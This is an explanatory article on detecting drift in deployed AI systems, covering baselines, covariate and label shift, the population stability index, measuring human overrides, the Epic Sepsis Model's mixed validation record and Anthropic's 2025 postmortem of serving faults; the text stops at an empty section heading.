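# Monitoring drift after AI deployment: baselines, team skills and human overrides

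## What can change after an AI system is put to work

In artificial intelligence (AI) monitoring, drift is a lasting change that begins after people start using a system for real work. The system may receive different kinds of cases, its results may get worse, or the staff who work with it may lose a skill. To identify these changes, the organisation needs a baseline, which is a measurement it makes before or at deployment and compares with later ones.

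Test results from before an AI system's release may stop applying once the system is in use. A hospital that buys a model to predict which patients will deteriorate has normally seen results from tests on past patients. Those results hold for one patient population, one version of the software, one way of recording blood pressure and one group of nurses. Any of these can change while the software keeps producing risk scores in the same format.

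Four things can drift after an AI system is deployed. The cases it receives can change, as when a support agent deployed to reset passwords starts to receive disputed charges. The right answers can change, as when a new guideline makes last year's correct treatment wrong. The vendor can change the model by retraining or replacing it. The people who use the system can also change. For example, a doctor who has read scans with AI help for a year may read them less well without it, or may have stopped looking for its mistakes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that one workshop participant called this kind of change in users' behaviour "interpretive drift".

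### Changed cases and changed answers

Statistics has names for changes in the cases and in their right answers. Write X for a case as the system receives it and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives how often each pair turns up, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Here P(X) is the mix of cases, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each answer given the case, which a predictive model is trained to estimate. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, defines three kinds of shift by which factor changes. An email spam filter can illustrate all three, where X is the message and Y is whether the recipient considers it spam.

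Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, someone who uses an email filter might join a gardening club and start getting more newsletters about compost, while any given message remains as welcome or unwelcome as before. The filter performs worse only if it never learned to classify newsletters.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, spam might rise from 20 to 40 percent of mail while spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before. If a phrase is three times as common in spam as in ordinary mail, the odds that a message containing it is spam are (20/80) × 3 = 0.75 at the old rate, a probability of 43 percent. At the new rate, the odds are (40/60) × 3 = 2, a probability of 67 percent. A filter that still assumes the old rate will underestimate the probability of spam and let too much of it through.

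Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, a recipient who starts looking for a house gets the same property adverts as last month but now wants them.

Real changes are seldom this clear-cut. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list a change in how common an outcome is as one cause of concept drift. This fits the arithmetic above, because when the base rate changes, the right probability for the same message changes too. They also point out that inputs rarely stay the same while the answers change, so a test may detect a change without showing which part changed.

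The distinction matters in practice because cases are easy to observe, while right answers are often slow or expensive to obtain. Much routine monitoring therefore covers only the inputs and the model's scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on systems that make risk decisions, explains that measures that detect a shift in P(X) cannot detect a change in P(Y | X). For the house-hunter, charts of the incoming mail and the filter's scores stay flat while wanted messages go into the spam folder, so somebody has to open the folder to find the errors.

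### What a baseline has to contain

People cannot tell these changes apart using only a single accuracy figure from launch day. A usable baseline starts with a dated sample of real cases, stored with the system's outputs and the right answers, so that people can later regrade the outputs or split the cases in new ways.

The organisation needs to break the sample down by task type and difficulty. For each type, it records how often the system completes the task, how long the task takes, how good the result is and how often a human steps in. The resulting table is the task completion profile.

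The baseline also needs to be broken down by person. Someone's performance with the system (assisted performance) can hold steady or rise while their performance without it (unaided skill) falls. Unaided skill is the only part of the baseline that nobody can reconstruct later, because staff can't be tested as they were a year ago. A team average is a poor substitute for individual results. Five middling readers can have the same average as a mix of excellent and weak ones, but the skill distribution, from weakest to strongest, may respond to the tool quite differently in each group. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also lists override rates and users' response times among the indicators that a hospital should define in advance.

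The model version can also change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, logs the access point, model identifier and snapshot date with every call. An analyst can then estimate an unannounced model change instead of treating it as noise. These details are easy to lose, and the deposited files for one subset of the protocol's own data lack them.

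A baseline needs a tolerance, which is the largest deterioration the organisation will accept. The organisation has to set it before anyone sees the later results, or it could choose a limit that excuses whatever decline it finds. Dolin and colleagues describe two kinds of tolerance, a maximum fall from the baseline and an absolute minimum level of performance. It is worth using both, because a team that renews its baseline every quarter could lose one point each time and never breach a two-point limit. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, so that a small decline triggers an investigation and a dangerous one can suspend the tool.

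The tolerance should also cover subgroups. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85 percent accuracy in one hospital and 83 percent in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but it could hide a severe drop in accuracy for some patients, such as those on a particular drug. In their method, experts choose beforehand the smallest group and the smallest deterioration that count. Few organisations have all this in place, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and deviation thresholds among the field's gaps.

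### When the mix of tasks moves

With a baseline in hand, the simplest thing to track is the mix of cases. Banks have done so for a long time, because they cannot wait for the outcome. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5 percent, it learns only after the 12-month outcome period whether about five of them defaulted. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the measure that most banks use in the meantime, the population stability index:

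PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

The analyst sorts cases into groups. For each group, q is its share of cases at the baseline and p is its share now. The index is a sum with one term for each group. The two factors in a term are both positive if the group's share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk, so no term is ever negative. The index is zero only when no share has changed.

Suppose an AI agent handles three types of support ticket, and its completion rate for each type is the same at the baseline and six months later.

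| Ticket type | Baseline share (q) | Later share (p) | Completion rate at both times | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 50% | 30% | 95% | 0.102 |
| Billing questions | 30% | 30% | 85% | 0 |
| Disputed charges | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.139 |
| All tickets | 100% | 100% | 85%, then 78% | 0.241 |

The index comes to about 0.24, and overall completion falls from 85 to 78 percent. The whole seven-point fall comes from the change in the mix of work. Applying the baseline shares to the later completion rates gives 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 85, so the agent would do as well as before on the old mix. A manager who sees only the overall completion rate will probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent got worse.

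The fall still affects customers, since 22 of every 100 tickets now go unfinished, up from 15. It counts as harmful drift if the tolerance applies to the overall rate and is smaller than seven points. Reweighting identifies the cause, which determines the remedy. Here the remedy is probably more staff for disputed charges, since returning to last quarter's model would change nothing.

A change in the mix of tickets can also hide a decline in performance. If the shares move to 70, 20 and 10 percent while the completion rates drop to 92, 80 and 50 percent, overall completion rises slightly to 85.4 percent, even though the agent got worse at every type of ticket. On the baseline mix, it would complete 80 percent.

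Singh, Xia and colleagues give the general form of this calculation. They first change the mix of cases while keeping the old error rate for each kind of case, which isolates the effect of the mix. They then change the error rates, which isolates the effect of a changed link between cases and answers. In the example where an easier mix hid a decline in performance, their method attributes a gain of 4.5 points to the mix and a loss of 4.1 to worse performance, whereas reweighting to the baseline mix gives a loss of 5. The two losses differ because their method weights the changes in error rates by the new mix instead of the baseline mix. A team should choose one method and use it consistently.

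These comparisons depend on how tickets are grouped. If disputed charges become harder without changing their label, reweighting will attribute the decline to the agent, so the profile needs to include difficulty as well as type. A ticket type that did not exist at the baseline has no old rate to compare with. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing performance only on cases that both periods share. New ticket types also affect the index, which du Pisanie and colleagues note becomes infinite when a group is empty in one period and occupied in the other.

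An index of 0.24 is a small change by the customary rule of thumb in credit scoring, which treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small one, and anything higher as a substantial one. But some monitoring tools raise an alarm at 0.2, so the same ticket data would set off an alert in some offices but not others. For comparison, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) applied the index to a model's scores on loans from the platform Lending Club, where it rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018 as borrowers and lending standards changed.

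The rule of thumb also ignores the number of cases. When nothing has changed, the index, suitably rescaled, follows a known distribution in large samples. By that approximation, and treating the baseline shares as exact, an unchanged mix of three ticket types would reach 0.24 about one time in twenty if the later sample held only 25 tickets, but almost never if it held 200. False alarms become more likely with more groups. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data with no drift, using ten groups and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) reported drift only for weeks with at least 30 observations and at least five per group. With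 ten groups, that minimum is 50 observations, the same number that produced an alarm every day in Singh's simulation.

With very large samples, ordinary significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 percent, and a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent, though hardly any banker would care about the difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues do not review how a detected change affects the predictions, and the index does not measure it, so that effect has to be measured separately.

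### Four outcomes of human review

The people who review an AI system's outputs need to be measured separately from the system. Each output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, so each review has one of four outcomes. The table counts these outcomes for two hypothetical reviewers who each see 100 outputs, ten of which are wrong.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
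| Right output accepted | 90 | 80 |
| Right output overridden | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong output overridden | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong output accepted (a missed error) | 0 | 10 |

Suppose two reviewers each override ten of 100 AI outputs. Reviewer A catches every mistake, while reviewer B catches none and replaces ten good answers with worse ones. Their override rates are identical, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in a review of 22 experiments titled *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly point out that agreement rates don't show whether the agreement was deserved. They use the common terms over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may be making fewer mistakes or the reviewers may have stopped reading its outputs.

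The four counts don't show whether a reviewer who accepted a right output judged it well or already held the same opinion. To separate the two, most of the experiments in the review had people answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. This shows who changed a wrong answer to a right one and who did the reverse. The evidence is limited for anyone monitoring professionals, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly lay people and crowd workers.

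In daily work the right answer is often unknown and real errors may be rare, so missed errors are hard to count. One remedy is to plant errors, inserting outputs known to be wrong to see whether the reviewer catches them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises to detect over-reliance. Its scheme compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, so it allows for cases where the two are about equally good and following the AI does no harm.

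### Drift that nobody measures and drift that does harm

Unmonitored drift is drift in something that nobody is measuring or comparing with a baseline. Harmful drift raises errors or costs beyond the tolerance. Either can occur without the other.

Monitoring is common in American hospitals but patchy. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79 percent monitored it after implementation, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). ASTP reports that fewer monitored all or most of their models. How often harm occurs is less clear. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset pairs, but cautions that this figure does not estimate how many deployed tools will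 degrade.

Some measured drift appears harmless. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's AUROC hardly changed. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This AUROC was an average over 14 findings, so it could have hidden a decline in some of them. When the researchers shifted the patient mix artificially, scores for single findings were more sensitive than the averages.

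Drift can also be unmonitored and harmless. If the bank with half a percentage point more men never counted them, it would probably lose nothing. But someone eventually has to measure something to know that unmonitored drift is harmless.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes both a visible and a hidden case of harmful drift. The study followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. In the visible case, a system used scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 at validation to 0.83 in the first six months and 0.79 afterwards. A hospital that tracked AUROC with a tolerance of 0.05 would have caught this drift.

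The same hospital would have missed the drift in a system that predicted deterioration on the wards. In the first six months, the system's AUROC slipped only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, was already getting worse. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme, dropped from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. The model still ranked patients nearly as well as before but gave them the wrong risks, and ward staff worked from a list that used a fixed risk threshold. For anyone tracking only AUROC, this drift was unmonitored and harmful. Kopanitsa measured predictions, not patients' health, so the harm here is error in the risk estimates. The decline coincided with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory values, and had little to do with patient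 demographics. The hospital could have counted these missing and late inputs the same day, without waiting for patient outcomes.

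## A sepsis warning model in hospitals

Hospitals have had most of these problems with one product, the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is easiest to treat early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022.

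Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff, who can examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. The score ranks patients by risk, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis. For the first version, Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose 6.

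A hospital can monitor the model's input data, its alerts and patients' outcomes, although the recorded outcomes depend on how the hospital defines sepsis.

### Why Michigan's figures differed from Epic's

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 test by Michigan Medicine researchers on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, in which the AUROC was 0.63. The model alerted on 18 percent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Many of the correct alerts also gave staff no new information. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7 percent) triggered an alert and had not received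 timely antibiotics.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies.

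The timing of the predictions matters as much as the definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in three ways. They counted every prediction up to discharge, then only those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. For the third score, they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since these orders suggest that staff already suspected sepsis. In the table, sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

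| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is no better than guessing. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Part of the fall may also be because the earliest predictions were based on less data.

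The table shows why a baseline record needs to include which predictions were counted. A hospital that recorded 0.87 at launch and 0.62 a year later might conclude that the model had become much worse, when an analyst had only changed which predictions to count.

The model's performance also varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7 percent, which means chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A vendor's figure from other hospitals is therefore a poor substitute for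 a local baseline.

### Alerts during COVID-19

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the first version's alerts between November 2019 and April 2020, allowing at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

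Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the cancellations alone would have raised the alert rate only to 14 percent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise came from additional alerts.

The weekly figures also show why a hospital should track both the number of alerts and the share of patients who trigger them. One week after the first cases, there were 911 alerts a day, down from 921 the week before, but the share of patients triggering them had already risen from 9 to 11 percent. The share was the earlier signal of a change in patients, while the number of alerts better reflects the workload nurses experience.

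Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the extra alerts were wrong. They note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources, and that many hospitals had designed their responses to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit COVID-19.

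Staff can also stop responding to alerts without anybody pausing the system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors. A hospital can detect this by logging acknowledgements, but not by counting alerts alone.

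### The revised model

The second version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems just after it went live. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, which kept running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site.

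The sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were false.

The validation also showed that hospitals need to monitor how quickly complete blood count results arrive. In a patient's first hour, the new version's scores are unreliable until that result is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a result, who made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If a hospital's laboratory slowed down, more patients would develop sepsis before their first usable score. The AUROC might not reflect this, because it covers only the patients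 who remain in the analysis.

Dutta and colleagues tested how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran a locally trained second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States, from March to August 2024, without showing its scores to staff. They then graded the same scores from 198,494 encounters against three established definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
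|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The sepsis definition that gave the highest AUROC did not give the most reliable alerts. SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, so a larger share of alerts was false under SEP-1 at any threshold. The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times. The median warning time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 but only 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

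The new version depends less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one. When Dutta and colleagues excluded predictions made after staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC hardly changed, but it fell to 0.75 under Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test. They also calculated the AUROC for each week of the study and found no drift.

A third choice is whether to evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using the second version of the model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour's prediction against whether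 sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Grading by patient makes the model look better than grading by hour because it ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered days before falling ill. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, since their median stay was under five hours, against nearly seven days for those with sepsis. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse sees, but its results depend on the time window the analyst picks.

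Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital that introduces muting needs a new baseline, even if the model is the same, because the system its staff use has changed.

By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 validations make a good case for switching, but they don't establish that the second version saves lives, because none of them measured its effect on patients' health.

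### When a correct alert looks false

Everything so far assumes that the record shows what would have happened to the patient without an alert, which may stop being true once staff act on alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of many alert systems, associates their introduction with a 19 percent lower risk of death. If acting on an alert can prevent a death, it can presumably also prevent some of the organ damage that defines sepsis. A patient spared that damage never meets the criteria for sepsis, so the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

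Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without preventive treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would develop sepsis. The hospital first runs the model with its scores hidden, then switches the alerts on, and staff treat all 100 flagged patients. The model gives every patient the same score as before.

| | Scores hidden | Treatment prevents half of the 40 cases | Treatment prevents three quarters |
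|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Sepsis among 900 other patients | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The model appears to perform worse as the treatment becomes more effective. A hospital with a tolerance of five percentage points would suspend the model while it was preventing 20 or 30 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients.

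Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect by altering the records behind a published hospital model. In one simulation, the measured AUROC dropped as staff treated more of the flagged patients and the treatments worked more often, although the model's real accuracy never changed. In another, a rise of 16 percentage points in the probability of treatment made the measured positive predictive value about 65 percent too low in relative terms.

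The last row of the table doesn't change, because staff do nothing new for patients without an alert. A rise in sepsis among unflagged patients is therefore a more reliable sign of trouble than a fall in the share of correct alerts. It can still be misleading if the hospital's patients become sicker overall, or if staff start to watch unflagged patients less closely.

Retraining on these records can turn the apparent decline into a real one. In the middle column, patients with the warning signs developed sepsis 20 percent of the time, so a retrained model would assign them a 20 percent risk. If the hospital sends alerts at 30 percent, these patients no longer trigger one. Staff don't treat them early, and 40 of them develop sepsis. The next retraining would reflect this higher rate and restore the alerts, which could then switch off and on with each update.

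Staff behaviour can also bias the figures upwards. Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection partly by whether staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the record may then show sepsis, and the false alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 validation. They found that sepsis rates after the new version went live did not differ significantly from historical rates, and they note that all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel each other out.

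### Measuring what would have happened

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) point out that proposals to monitor medical AI with methods from statistical process control largely assume that the algorithm doesn't affect its surroundings. Hospitals have several ways to deal with a model that does affect its surroundings, and each has a drawback.

The most direct method is to withhold alerts for a random share of patients and measure accuracy among them. In the example above, a hospital that withheld one alert in ten would need about 10,000 patients to collect 100 withheld alerts. It could then estimate the positive predictive value at 40 percent, give or take about ten points. If staff relied entirely on the alerts, 40 of those 100 patients would develop sepsis, including 20 whom treatment would have spared. Doctors who spotted sepsis unaided would reduce the number of avoidable cases, but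 the objection to withholding alerts gets stronger as they become part of normal care.

A hospital can avoid this by measuring before staff see any scores, as Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues did. This kind of silent trial gives a clean baseline but delays any benefit. It doesn't cover later years, and the hospital may not be able to switch the alerts off for a new trial. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

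Kamran and colleagues' method discards predictions made after staff begin to act, and it doesn't require withholding alerts. It works well for checking whether an alert came early enough to be useful. However, a correct early alert can still count as false if treatment prevents the outcome it predicted.

Some developers include treatment as a model input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this works only if treated and untreated patients are comparable after accounting for the model's other inputs. They seldom are, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest. The model may then learn to associate treatment with higher risk, which widens the gap between its predictions and the recorded outcomes.

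Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate the missing outcomes instead. Their correction for the positive predictive value is:

true value = observed value − (effect of the model on the sepsis rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example where treatment prevents half the cases, the sepsis rate is 3 percent with the model and would be 5 percent without it, so the effect is −2 percentage points. The model flags 10 percent of patients, so the formula gives 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, which is correct.

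Nobody can observe the 5 percent once staff are acting on the alerts, and last year's rate may no longer apply because patients and medical practice change. The method therefore multiplies the share of patients treated by the treatment's effect on their risk, before and after deployment, and takes the difference. In the example, nobody received preventive treatment before deployment. Afterwards, 10 percent of patients did, and it lowered their risk by 20 points on average, which again gives −2 points.

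In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 30 percentage points instead of 20, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 50 percent and could miss a real decline of ten points. Estimating the effect from hospital records requires data on every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that none is missing. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet fit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

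The hospital could also track deaths from sepsis instead of measuring the model. Deaths matter most to patients, but the trend is hard to interpret. Deaths might stay level because the model is poor, staff ignore it or the treatment doesn't work, and they might fall because of the season.

### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests. They cite a review that found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

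They want hospitals to test separately for changed data and for worse performance. One test starts from the assumption that the data have the same distribution as at the baseline. If it finds a change, a second test starts from the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is performance at baseline and M₁ is current performance. If the second test rejects H₀, the hospital looks for the affected patient groups and considers recalibrating the model. Unlike an informal check, a formal test lets the hospital decide in advance what rate of false alarms to accept.

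The performance test requires labels showing which patients really had sepsis, and these arrive late. Under the criteria that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a case requires a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction, which can appear up to a day after the suspected infection. Unless someone suspects an infection and orders a culture, the patient cannot count as a sepsis case, so the data leave out some of the cases that both the model and the staff missed.

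With few labels, a test can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose the positive predictive value falls from 40 to 20 percent and the tolerance is five points. With 100 labelled alerts in each period, a standard one-sided test gives a p-value just under 1 percent, which is strong evidence that the fall exceeds the tolerance. With only 20, it is about 14 percent, and most analysts would not raise an alarm.

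Dolin and colleagues suggest supplementing scarce labels with substitutes such as laboratory results, billing codes or earlier outcomes, but warn that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time. For sepsis, using billing codes would repeat the weakness that the Michigan researchers criticised in Epic's original figures.

More labels would not solve the problem of prevented cases. The same fall from 40 to 20 percent occurred in the example when staff successfully treated half the patients who would have developed sepsis. The test would correctly detect that fewer flagged patients had sepsis, but the hospital would be wrong to take this as proof that the model was failing. To test the model itself, the hospital would have to use outcomes from patients whose alerts were withheld, or correct for the effect of treatment and include the uncertainty of that correction in the test.

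## Hosted language models that change under their users

In most of the sepsis cases, the model stayed the same while patients and staff changed. A hosted language model can change too. It runs on the provider's servers and customers send it text over the internet, so the provider can alter it without customers installing anything.

A hosted model's answers depend partly on the provider's choice of hardware and of the software that turns the model's calculations into text. In a finished product, the provider also writes the standing instructions, called the system prompt, and decides how long the model reasons before it answers. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

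### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traced complaints about poor answers to three faults in the company's servers and software.

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic caused many more to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent. A user's follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message.

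The second fault corrupted the model's output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer could contain Thai characters and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the software picked each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks at random among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

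| Fault | Models | Began | Ended | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began 4 September and reached all of Anthropic's own services by 16 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Not given |
| Wrong choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) | Not given |

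Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a task after making one. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change.

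Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Customers could not have used the model's version number to detect the 56.5 hours in which Opus 4.1 gave worse answers. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic says it does not change a released model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without changing the version number. The faults were outside the weights, so a customer's log would have shown the same version throughout.

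### Coding tools that got worse

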